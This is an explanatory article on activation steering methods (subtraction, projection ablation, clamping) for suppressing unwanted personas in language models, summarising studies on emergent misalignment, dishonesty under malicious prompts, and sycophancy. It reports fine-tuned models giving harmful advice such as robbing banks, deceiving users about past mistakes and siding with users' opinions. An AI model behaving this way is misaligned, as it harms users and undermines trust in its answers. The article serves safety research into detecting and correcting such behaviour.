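# Subtraction, projection ablation and clamping as ways to steer a language model away from an unwanted persona

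## What steering against a persona changes inside a model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing the weights set in training. Steering against a persona applies this technique to a model that has started to act out a character its developers do not want. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic".

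Researchers mostly use one of three edits. Subtraction removes the same amount of the persona from every steered token, projection ablation removes whatever amount each token has, and clamping holds the amount at a set value or within a limit. "Amount of the persona" has an exact meaning, based on how a language model processes text.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, each vector has 5,120 entries and passes through 48 layers. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes each layer as having two parts. An attention part brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Each part takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. This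 running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Since the layers only add to the stream, a change at one layer carries forward into all the later ones. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used this in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on two short prompts, "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between the resulting vectors at one layer. Then they added a multiple of that difference to the stream while the model processed a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unedited model continued with an insult and the edited one with a declaration of love. The method needed no further training, and edits in the middle layers worked best. Attention also carries the altered values to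 later tokens that draw on an edited one.

### Directions and projections

A direction is a vector of length one in the space of possible residual streams. The projection of a token onto a direction is the dot product of the token's residual stream and the direction, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. This number measures how far the token lies along the direction, and it is the "amount" that the edits change.

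To find a persona direction, researchers have the model answer the same questions with the trait and without it, usually by giving it two opposed system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation). They record the residual stream at a chosen layer and average it over the tokens of each response. The direction is the difference between the two sets of averages, scaled to length one.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fit a classifier to the two sets of averages and use its weights as the direction, instead of the plain difference between the sets. The two methods gave nearly the same direction for three of the four combinations of model and trait they tested, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.99 (1 would mean identical). The similarity was 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model,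 where the two sets overlap more.

Comparing two different responses also picks up differences in wording that have little to do with the persona. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids this by giving the model the same response after two different system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. Because the response tokens are identical, the difference reflects who the speaker is supposed to be. Nadaf kept four directions per subject area, though, which suggests that a single persona direction is a simplification.

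Studies also differ in which way their steering vectors point. Herbster and colleagues use vectors that point towards honesty or compassion, while Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use one that points towards the model's default helpful character. Here, *v* always points towards the unwanted persona, so the signs from those two studies are reversed.

### Why steer a model that training has already shaped

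Developers already train models to be helpful and harmless. That training can fail in several ways, and two of these failures serve as test cases for steering.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions and found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In a control that Nadaf describes, they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects,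 and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car advice and then asked it for quick ways to make money, and its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues linked misalignment to a persona by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream down into many mostly inactive units called features. One feature stood out, and they named it the "toxic persona". Steering the original model toward this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same effects in four open-weight models. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models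 and brought misaligned models back to near their baseline rates. These results are better evidence than a correlation because editing the features changed the behaviour in both directions.

Malicious system prompts are the other test case, and a more convenient one. Herbster and colleagues told a model that it had made a particular mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and then had the affected user ask about it. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differed only in a closing instruction, but the honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fell from 93 out of 100 with the honest version to 24 with the dishonest one. Lu and colleagues found a similar effect in three models, which gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when the prompt assigned them a harmful character and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when they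 received the question alone.

With a persona prompt, an experimenter can switch the persona on and off and compare the same model in both states. But the prompt is only a proxy for emergent misalignment, because the model is following an instruction in its context. In emergent misalignment, the change is in the weights, and the context may contain nothing suspicious. Steering that works against a prompted persona may not work against a fine-tuned one, so Herbster and colleagues tested both. For the fine-tuned case, they trained the same Llama model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

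Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 200 harmless samples and fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. A developer who knows that a model is misaligned may well prefer that method to steering. Herbster and colleagues argue for steering because it doesn't require knowing where the problem came from. Filters on inputs and outputs can catch a malicious prompt but miss a shift that arises without one, and protective training has to happen before the threat appears. Steering also barely slows the model. In their timings on Llama, speed per token differed by about 1% between steered and unsteered runs, which they attribute to noise. But steering requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed service cannot use it. Other groups have also reported that prompting or fine-tuning works better, a gap that Herbster and colleagues attribute largely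 to the data used to find the steering direction and the choice of layer.

### One form for the edits

Write *h* for a token's vector at the steered layer and *p* for its projection onto *v*. The vector splits into a part along the direction, *pv*, and a remainder at right angles to it. The edits replace *p* with some new value, *g(p)*, and leave the remainder alone:

*h′ = h + (g(p) − p)v*

The choice of *g* is then all that separates them.

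| Edit | New projection |
|---|---|
| Subtraction | *g(p) = p − a*, with the same *a* for every token |
| Projection ablation | *g(p) = 0* |
| Clamping to a ceiling | *g(p) = min(p, t)*, where *t* is the limit |

This common form was made up for the comparison. The studies write their edits in other ways, though some come close. One method of Herbster and colleagues adds *(s − p)v* to each token on the wrong side of a boundary, where *s* is a target value, so *g(p)* equals *s* for those tokens and *p* for the rest. Lu and colleagues keep the projection onto their helpful direction above a floor, which is the same as keeping the projection onto the reversed direction below a ceiling.

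The amount *a* is a distance along *v*. Most studies instead report a steering coefficient, but they scale it differently, so coefficients from different studies can't be compared directly. Herbster and colleagues define a coefficient of 1 as the gap between the average projections of good and bad responses, while Wang and colleagues scale theirs to the typical length of the vectors at the chosen layer.

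The formula covers one token at one layer. Whether to edit tokens in both the prompt and the response, or only in the response, is a separate choice. The remainder of the vector stays the same only at the edited layer. Every later layer computes from the altered vector, so a change along a single direction can affect knowledge or grammar, and later layers may add back some of the removed component.

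### Three example tokens

Suppose three tokens at some layer have projections of 9, 3 and 1. The token at 9 comes from a misaligned answer. The tokens at 3 and 1 come from ordinary text, which has an average projection of 2 at this layer. These numbers are invented and the units arbitrary. An ideal edit would lower the 9 to the ordinary range and barely change the other two.

There is no reason to expect ordinary text to average zero. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports that the vectors in language models are typically offset from the origin in a consistent direction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a large offset in GPT-2, where the length of the average vector grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. At the last layer, the averages for individual kinds of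 token are only about 0.3 times as far from this overall average as it is from zero. The component of the offset along a persona direction varies by model and trait, and could be negative or close to zero. The 2 in the example stands for any case in which zero is not neutral.

The example is also tidier than real data, where aligned and misaligned tokens can overlap. Herbster and colleagues found that aligned and misaligned text remain separable at the level of single tokens, so it is reasonable to edit each token according to its own projection. The two groups hardly overlap for compassion, but they partly overlap for honesty. Some misaligned tokens therefore lie within the ordinary range, and no rule based on *p* alone can sort every token correctly.

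### How researchers measure suppression and damage

The usual measure of suppression is a trait score. A second language model, called the judge, uses a written rubric to rate how strongly each response shows the trait. Herbster and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100. Their honesty judge also receives a statement of what really happened, and its rubric runs from confident deception (0 to 14) to full disclosure (90 to 100). Since they score the wanted trait, a higher number means better suppression of the persona. The unsteered scores are 93 and 24, so an edit has 69 points to recover.

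A trait score is not enough, because too strong an edit can make a model produce gibberish, which scores low simply because it contains no lies or criminal advice. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar problem in experiments that steer models towards misalignment. In Qwen3.5-27B, misalignment was worst at a moderate steering strength, and the paper warns against mistaking the degenerate text that comes with stronger steering for a recovery of safe behaviour. Researchers therefore add a coherence score, for which the judge ignores the trait and rates fluency, structure, grammar and relevance.

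Work on emergent misalignment often combines alignment and coherence scores into a misalignment rate. Under the protocol of Betley and colleagues, which Nadaf follows, an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Incoherent answers therefore count as not misaligned, so the rate falls whether an edit makes the model more aligned or just makes it incoherent. Only a separate coherence figure can distinguish the two. To guard against this problem, Herbster and colleagues choose settings that keep at least 90% of the aligned model's coherence, and Wang and colleagues use the strongest edit that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

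The misalignment rates are less precise than their decimal places imply. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the rate at a cut-off of 30 mostly reflects how often it gave one particular score. The rates also depend on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Comparing an edited model with the unedited one in the same study is therefore safer than comparing rates across studies.

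Coherence scores don't detect fluent answers that are wrong, so researchers also use standard benchmarks. The most common is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The unsteered Llama model scores 82.2% on it, and guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Herbster and colleagues add two tests of open-ended answers and also count repeated sentences in long conversations. Lu and colleagues use a harder version of MMLU and tests of mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. They included emotional intelligence because they suspected that their edit might weaken "soft skills". The benchmark questions give the model no malicious persona to act out, so a lower score measures fairly directly what an edit does to ordinary tokens, the ones at 3 and 1 in the example.

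## Subtracting a fixed multiple of the direction

The experimenter picks a layer, multiplies the persona vector by a coefficient, and subtracts the result from the residual stream of each steered token. In the common form above, this is *h′ = h − av*. The edit doesn't depend on the token's own projection onto the vector, so the projection doesn't need to be measured while the model runs.

Turner and colleagues introduced the procedure and tuned both the layer and the coefficient. Many later studies use a layer near the middle of the model and vary only the coefficient. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses layer 16 or 20 of a 7-billion-parameter model and gives each persona its own coefficient, chosen to keep the text coherent.

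### What a coefficient of 1 means

Subtracting *c* times a vector of length *L* moves each token's activation by a distance *a = cL*, so a reader needs to know *L* to convert the coefficient *c* into a distance. Researchers choose *L* in different ways.

*Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) uses the raw mean difference without rescaling it. Herbster and colleagues use the gap between good and bad responses, so a coefficient of 1 moves an average bad response to the position of an average good one.

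These two conventions are nearly the same. If the direction is the mean difference, its raw length equals the gap. If the direction comes from a classifier, the gap equals the length of the mean difference multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two directions. Based on the similarities given earlier, the gap is about 20% smaller than that length for honesty in Qwen and at most 6% smaller in the other three cases.

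Other choices of unit give very different coefficients. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, scale their vectors to length one, so the coefficient is the distance the activation moves. Wang and colleagues measure the coefficient in multiples of the typical length of the residual stream at the chosen layer.

Suppose that misaligned answers average 9 and ordinary text averages 2, as in the three-token example, and that a typical residual stream vector has length 100. The same edit, a subtraction of 6, then goes by three different coefficients:

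| What a coefficient of 1 subtracts | Study | Coefficient for a distance of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | Kelkar and colleagues | 6 |
| The gap between good and bad responses (7 units) | Wu and Henriksson; Herbster and colleagues | 0.86 |
| The typical vector length (100 units) | Wang and colleagues | 0.06 |

Even within one convention, coefficients don't carry over between models. Kelkar and colleagues used 2,000 for Gemma 2 27B and 200 for Qwen 3 32B. They found this tenfold difference by observing where each model broke down, and attributed it to Qwen's smaller activations at the steered layer. When they applied 2,000 to Qwen along a random direction, the model gave repetitive non-answers to all 16 of their factual test claims.

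Dividing by the typical vector length would correct for that difference between models, but a coefficient also depends on how many layers the experimenter edits. Wu and Henriksson use a coefficient of 2.0 at a single layer. The fact-retention experiment described below also arrives at 2.0, but it subtracts at every layer. Because the residual stream is a running total, those subtractions accumulate, so the two coefficients are not comparable.

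### Overshoot

Subtracting 6 from the three example tokens turns 9, 3 and 1 into 3, −3 and −5. The misaligned token is now in the ordinary range, but the other two, which were already in that range, are now far below it. The token that started at 1 is now 7 below the ordinary average of 2, as far as the misaligned token was above it before the edit. This is overshoot, where the subtraction that corrects a misaligned token also pushes ordinary tokens below the ordinary range.

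Tuning the coefficient cannot remove the problem, because subtraction moves all tokens by the same amount. The highest and lowest of the three stay 8 units apart however large *a* is. If the ordinary range runs from 1 to 3, the misaligned token must move down by at least 6 to enter it, but the token at 3 can move down by at most 2 before leaving it, and the token at 1 cannot move down at all. Subtracting 3 as a compromise gives 6, 0 and −2, which leaves the first token misaligned and pushes the other two below the ordinary range. This would explain why Herbster and colleagues found that fixed steering reduced general ability more than methods that leave aligned tokens alone.

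A token on the far side might express the opposite trait, since researchers usually build the direction from two opposed prompts. Or it might land in a region the model rarely reached during training, which later layers may handle badly. The study by Wu and Henriksson offers some evidence of both.

Wu and Henriksson steered three models that had no unwanted persona to begin with, so nearly every token was an ordinary one. They steered Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b towards and away from seven traits, including evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. Steering away from a trait is the subtraction discussed here. The models wrote short answers to ten school exam questions in science and English, and GPT-5.2 marked the answers from 0 to 1.

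On Qwen3-4B, subtracting any of the seven vectors lowered the quality of the answers. Some of the largest drops came from subtracting the humorous and hallucinating vectors, which should make a model more serious and more factual. Adding the vectors often lowered quality too, and Wu and Henriksson conclude that persona vectors often act much more as general disturbances than as controls for style. The steered answers included fabricated evidence, internal contradictions and leaked planning text.

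Steering had little effect on Qwen3-32B. When Wu and Henriksson steered towards the traits, its marks moved by 0.021 on average, against 0.172 for Qwen3-4B, and none of its changes in either direction was statistically significant. The larger model may have been steered less strongly, so this result doesn't establish that larger models tolerate steering better. Both models received the same coefficient on raw vectors, but the resulting shift, relative to the typical length of the residual stream, may well differ between them.

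The effect also depended on the type of question. Steering towards the traits moved Qwen3-4B's marks by an average of 0.261 on English questions and 0.070 on science questions. For Qwen3-32B, the averages were 0.105 and 0.010. Questions that call for interpretation leave more room for steering to have a visible effect, so a factual benchmark will probably understate the damage to open-ended writing.

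In a second experiment, the steered models marked answers themselves. Subtracting the evil vector from gpt-oss-20b raised the average mark it gave by 0.233, from a baseline of 0.525. Subtracting the hallucinating vector instead lowered it by 0.101. The unsteered model was not meaningfully evil, so the first result looks like overshoot into the opposite trait, making the model too generous to mark properly. The average marks given by the two Qwen models shifted by no more than 0.03.

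### Losing learned facts

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes an experiment on newly learned facts that shows more clearly the downsides subtraction can have when it does suppress the trait. The experiment starts from the problem that a model can't easily distinguish a true statement it has never seen from an invented one. Fine-tuning on new facts may therefore also teach the model to assert things it isn't sure of, which would increase hallucination.

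The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and rephrase each one as 20 question-and-answer conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these conversations, then subtracted the hallucination vector at every layer while the model answered questions. A judge model rated 200 responses to 20 separate questions for hallucination on a scale from 0 to 100. To test recall, they asked about each fact in a new wording, and they also ran MMLU.

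Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. (The starting figure is above zero because a model can infer some later events from earlier ones.) Subtraction with a coefficient of 2.0 returned the hallucination score to its baseline of about 20, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%, losing nearly two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning. MMLU scores also dropped substantially.

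Overshoot is probably only part of the explanation. If the hallucination direction partly represents a willingness to state unfamiliar things, then recalling a recently learned fact depends on the component that the edit removes. Subtracting a direction for cruelty might not cause this problem. The fall in MMLU scores is harder to explain this way and suggests more general damage, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge that the model had long before the fine-tuning. Steering at every layer also changes the model more than the single-layer edits in most other studies, so 37% may be a pessimistic figure for subtraction in general.

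The researchers avoided this loss with preventative steering, which applies the steering during fine-tuning instead of afterwards. At a coefficient of 1.25, it held hallucination at the same baseline, kept accuracy on the new facts at 79%, and left the MMLU score intact. However, preventative steering can't help someone who receives a model that already has the unwanted trait.

### How stronger steering breaks the text

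If a moderate coefficient leaves some of the persona in place, the obvious response is to raise it. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested coefficients from 1 to 20 when steering Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, ranging from punctuation habits and personality traits to deception and impersonations of Marie Curie. They only added vectors to elicit a behaviour, so their results are only indirect evidence about subtraction.

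Trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier than personas such as pirates or vegans did, which suggests a narrower useful range for the traits that matter most to safety. Averaged over all trials, steered responses scored 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for responses to a prompt that described the persona. A well-chosen coefficient would presumably do better than the average.

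Bas and Novak also looked for ways to predict a good coefficient. Vectors built from more examples could be applied more strongly before the text collapsed, though Bas and Novak illustrate this with only one persona, the vegan. The separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation (−0.045) with the trait scores of the steered responses across the 50 behaviours. It is unclear whether this counts against using the class gap as a yardstick, because they describe the separation as a difference in activations in one passage and as a difference in trait scores in another.

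*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) prints samples of this collapse, all from amplifying a trait. In one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers a question about household recycling under a prompt that already asks for humour. Without steering, the answer scores 87.9 for humour and 78.3 for coherence. At a coefficient of 1.0, humour rises to 91.2 and coherence falls to 45.6. At 2.5, the answer is little more than the word "like", coherence is 0.3, and humour has dropped to 55.9.

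Izawa and colleagues also measured suppression, using six personas in two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Coherence held up for longer under subtraction than under addition, and began to fall once the steering went beyond what was needed to suppress the trait. This is the pattern we would expect from overshoot, but they did not track the projections of individual tokens to confirm it.

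Scores on MMLU, a standard benchmark, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the generated text was already incoherent. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question needs only a single letter, whereas in a long answer each distorted token becomes context for the next. Hallucination was the exception. A hallucination vector also lowered the same Qwen model's MMLU score in the fact-retention experiment, so this direction may be unusually entangled with knowledge.

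Perplexity, which here measures how poorly the unsteered model predicts a text, was also unreliable. In Qwen it worsened by a similar amount in both steering directions, although coherence collapsed much faster in one. In Llama it tracked coherence more closely, but not exactly. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell only modestly, and only after coherence had collapsed. An experimenter who checked only these three measures could choose a coefficient that makes the model unusable for writing.

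### Subtracting from a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues attribute the collapse to steering in the residual stream, where researchers usually steer. By the middle of the model, the residual stream holds the combined output of all earlier layers, so a vector computed from it also includes differences unrelated to the persona. Subtracting a large multiple of the vector subtracts a large multiple of those differences too. Overshoot is a separate problem, because even a vector without them would push ordinary tokens too far.

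Izawa and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the persona vector closer to where it arises in the model. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs together. They computed a persona vector for each head and took its dot product with the vector for the whole attention part to measure how much the head contributes. For every persona, three heads in layer 20 dominated in Qwen and three heads in layer 14 dominated in Llama. When they set high-scoring heads in Qwen to zero, starting with those three, a prompted persona weakened sharply while coherence and MMLU stayed stable. Removing random heads had no such effect.

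They then compared steering these heads with steering at four other sites. For each site, they calculated the average control over the trait while coherence stayed at 80 or above. Across the six personas and both steering directions, steering the three heads gave the best control in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The three Llama exceptions all involved amplifying a harmful persona, so the heads were the best site for suppressing all six personas in Llama.

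The size of the improvement varies, and not all of it comes from targeting individual heads. For suppressing humour in Llama, subtracting from the residual stream scored 40.7 at the end of a layer and 94.0 straight after the attention part, while subtracting from the three heads scored 100. In that case, a developer could get most of the benefit by moving the edit to just after attention, without analysing heads.

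The head edit still subtracts a fixed vector from every response token, so its success suggests that noise in the vector causes much of the incoherence and that overshoot matters less than the three-token example implies. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it doesn't control for how far the edit at each site moves a token along the persona direction. The head edit may be harder to apply in larger models, because Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

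### Steering towards a sceptic

A developer can also steer the model towards a character that lacks the unwanted trait by adding that character's vector, which is the same as subtracting its negative. Kelkar and colleagues tried this against sycophancy, using ready-made vectors from Lu and colleagues' published library of roles. Each vector is the difference between the model playing a role, such as Skeptic or Judge, and the model as its default assistant. No sycophancy data went into the vectors, but Kelkar and colleagues used such data to choose the coefficients.

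For comparison, they built a dedicated sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, and subtracted it. They tested both vectors on 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. Without steering, Gemma sided with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. In Gemma, the general-purpose Skeptic vector did as well as the dedicated one, lowering the rate by 9.6 percentage points compared with 8.9. In Qwen, the Skeptic vector lowered the rate by 18.1 points and the dedicated vector by 20.9.

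This result fits poorly with the idea that a persona is an amount along one direction. The Skeptic vector is nearly at right angles to the dedicated sycophancy vector, with a cosine similarity below 0.17 in both models. In Gemma the similarity is zero or slightly positive, so steering towards Skeptic leaves a token's projection onto the sycophancy direction unchanged or raises it slightly, yet the model becomes less sycophantic. Other roles had inconsistent effects. Steering towards Scientist reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen steering away from it did.

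Some of the effect may not depend on the direction. Kelkar and colleagues also steered with ten random vectors of the same length and measured how much each edit lowered the model's preference for the sycophantic answer, in log-probability. In Gemma, the random vectors lowered it by 0.15 on average and the Skeptic vector by 0.71. In Qwen, the random vectors lowered it by 0.76 on average, with wide variation, and the Skeptic vector by 1.82. A good part of the improvement in Qwen, whether from the Skeptic vector or the dedicated one, might therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

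Less agreement is only useful if the model still agrees with true statements. To check that it does, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. Qwen answered all 16 correctly with the Skeptic vector, with the dedicated vector, and without steering. An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* had claimed that the Skeptic vector did better than the dedicated vector on this test, but that advantage disappeared on review. The original scoring relied on keywords and had counted an explicit agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging.

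The check is small. A single AI reviewer graded saved excerpts, most of which stop at 500 characters, and it could see which edit had produced each response. Kelkar and colleagues did not run MMLU or any other test of general ability, so any wider damage to the model's abilities from steering towards the sceptic is unknown.

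## Projecting the direction out at every layer

Subtraction moves every token by the same distance. Projection ablation first measures how far the token lies along the persona direction, then removes exactly that much:

*h′ = h − (h · v)v*

The edit sets every token's projection onto *v* to zero, so the size of the change depends on the original projection. A token with a projection of 9 moves by 9 units, and a token with a projection of zero doesn't move. Running the edit a second time changes nothing, because no component along *v* remains. The formula only works if *v* has length one, since it removes too much with a longer vector and too little with a shorter one.

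Full removal needs no steering coefficient, so the experimenter does not have to search for a strength that suppresses the trait without degrading the text. They must still choose the direction, the layers and the tokens. The drawback, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes, is that full removal cannot control how strongly a model expresses the trait once the direction is removed, whereas a larger subtraction can push the model towards the opposite trait.

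The edit also removes the component along *v* whatever its sign, so replacing *v* with −*v* gives the same result. A token at −4, well on the wanted side, moves up to 0, towards the persona, whereas subtraction never moves a token in that direction.

### Why researchers repeat the edit across layers

The residual stream is a running total, so ablating the direction at one layer removes only what has been written along it so far. Suppose a token's final projection onto the direction is 9, with 5 written by the layers up to layer 20 and 4 by the later layers. Ablation at layer 20 removes the 5, and if the later layers still write 4, the final projection is 4. The later layers may write more or less than that because the edit has changed their input, but they won't necessarily write zero.

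A single edit near the end of the model has the opposite weakness. Earlier layers have already read the persona component by then and may have written its effects into other directions, which projecting out *v* doesn't remove.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) suggests that components in several layers write to a misalignment direction. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 36-layer model, one each on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. In each copy, the five attention heads that pushed the residual stream most strongly towards the misalignment direction measured at layer 23 lay between layers 17 and 22. Transplanting those five heads into the original model reproduced about 22% of the shift along the direction for the medical model, 48% for finance and 52% for sports, so other components must supply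 the rest. An edit at layer 18 alone would miss whatever the heads in layers 19 to 22 add.

These heads also affect behaviour. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of the five heads with the original model's output, the share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Coherence did not fall. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

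When several layers write to the persona direction, the usual response is to ablate it repeatedly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which popularised the edit, sets the projection to zero after every addition to the residual stream. Each ablation removes only what the model has written along the direction since the previous one, so the edits don't accumulate as repeated subtractions do.

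### One shared direction or one for each layer

Projecting the same direction *v* out at every layer guarantees that each layer's input has no component along *v*. But a model may represent a persona along different directions at different depths, so a direction measured in the middle layers may describe the persona poorly in the early ones.

The alternative is to estimate a separate direction for each layer, which should fit each layer better but weakens the guarantee. After the layer-24 direction is removed at layer 24, layer 25 can write along it again, and the edit at layer 25 won't fully remove it because that edit targets a slightly different direction. Separate directions may also remove more of the residual stream. In a 48-layer model, they could remove up to 48 different dimensions over the whole pass, while a shared direction removes one. The ablation tests described below don't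 compare the two designs, so these arguments are the only basis for choosing between them.

### Why zero need not be neutral

In the three-token example, ablation changes the values 9, 3 and 1 all to 0, which is below the ordinary average of 2.

| Edit | Token at 9 | Token at 3 | Token at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of 6 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| Projection ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reset to the ordinary average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

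In this example, ablation disturbs ordinary tokens much less than subtraction because the ordinary average is close to zero. Ablation leaves the two ordinary tokens 2 units below that average, while subtraction leaves them 5 and 7 units below. If every number were 18 higher, the tokens would start at 27, 21 and 19, and ordinary text would average 20. Subtracting 6 would still leave the ordinary tokens 5 and 7 units below average, because its effect depends only on the differences between tokens. Ablation would leave every token 20 units below average. If the ordinary average were negative, ablation would push ordinary text towards the persona.

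Researchers who switch off parts of a model to learn what those parts do have met the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for a model component, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. How much this matters varies between models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the researchers set the units most involved in grammatical agreement first to zero and then to their average value, and compared the resulting losses in accuracy. For five models whose average activations were close to zero, the two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages often differ clearly from zero. The experiment edited individual units, but the same reasoning applies to a direction, so setting it to zero is safe only where its average is already near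 zero.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* points out that ablating a direction may not leave the activation vector in a meaningful region, and reports that some models produce nonsense as a result. Dang and Ngo (2026) likewise find in *Centered Ablation* that removing a direction that overlaps the average activation also disturbs ordinary text.

In image-recognition networks, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting features to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. A plausible reason is that many features in these networks are inactive most of the time, so zero is their normal value and they seldom take the average. This reason would not apply to a persona direction in a residual stream, which has no comparable "off" state.

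### Resetting to the average instead

The repair is to put back the ordinary amount after removing the token's own amount. If *m* is the average projection of ordinary text at the edited layer, the edit becomes:

*h′ = h − (h · v − m)v*

In the common form, *g(p) = m*. With *m* = 2, the values for all three tokens become 2. This is an affine edit, meaning a linear edit plus a constant offset. Setting *m* to zero gives plain ablation.

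The offset doesn't have to weaken the removal. One test used in work on concept erasure is whether a linear classifier can still detect the concept in the edited vectors. If *v* is the difference between the average misaligned and average aligned vectors, removing it makes the two averages equal, so a linear classifier can no longer tell the two groups apart. Adding the offset doesn't change that, because it is the same for every token and so can't help distinguish misaligned tokens from aligned ones.

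The experimenter must measure *m*, and its value depends on what counts as ordinary text. Each layer needs a separate value, since the average vector can grow a great deal across layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes its averages over 20,000 samples and separately for each position in the text. It also describes optimal ablation, which replaces the average with the constant that gives the lowest loss. For a persona direction, that would mean choosing the value of *m* that least disturbs the model's predictions on ordinary text. Resample ablation instead takes the replacement value from a comparable input. For the token at 9, this could mean copying the projection of a similar token from an aligned answer, which would preserve some of the natural variation.

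Resetting to the average still removes that variation. The tokens at 3 and 1 were both ordinary, but the edit moves each by one unit to the same value. If the model used the difference between them, for example to set how confidently it states a claim, that information is lost. A ceiling on the projection would leave both tokens unchanged.

### Tests on misaligned models

Few studies seem to have tested projection ablation directly on misaligned models, but two preprints from 2026 each include such a test. Both set the projection to zero, so neither tests resetting it to the average.

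Nadaf tested a published version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. The edit removed up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf had extracted these directions from the model before any harmful fine-tuning, so they cannot simply reflect what the fine-tuning changed. Misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a relative reduction of 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Removing the same number of random directions gave 28.2%.

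The random control is weaker than it looks because four random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions hold, on average, less than 0.1% of a vector's squared length, while the persona directions hold considerably more. The control shows that removing any four directions is not enough to reduce misalignment, but not whether removing equally large components unrelated to the persona would reduce it. Nadaf did not run that comparison and gives no measure of the edit's side effects. Since incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, some loss of coherence could also have contributed to the fall in misalignment.

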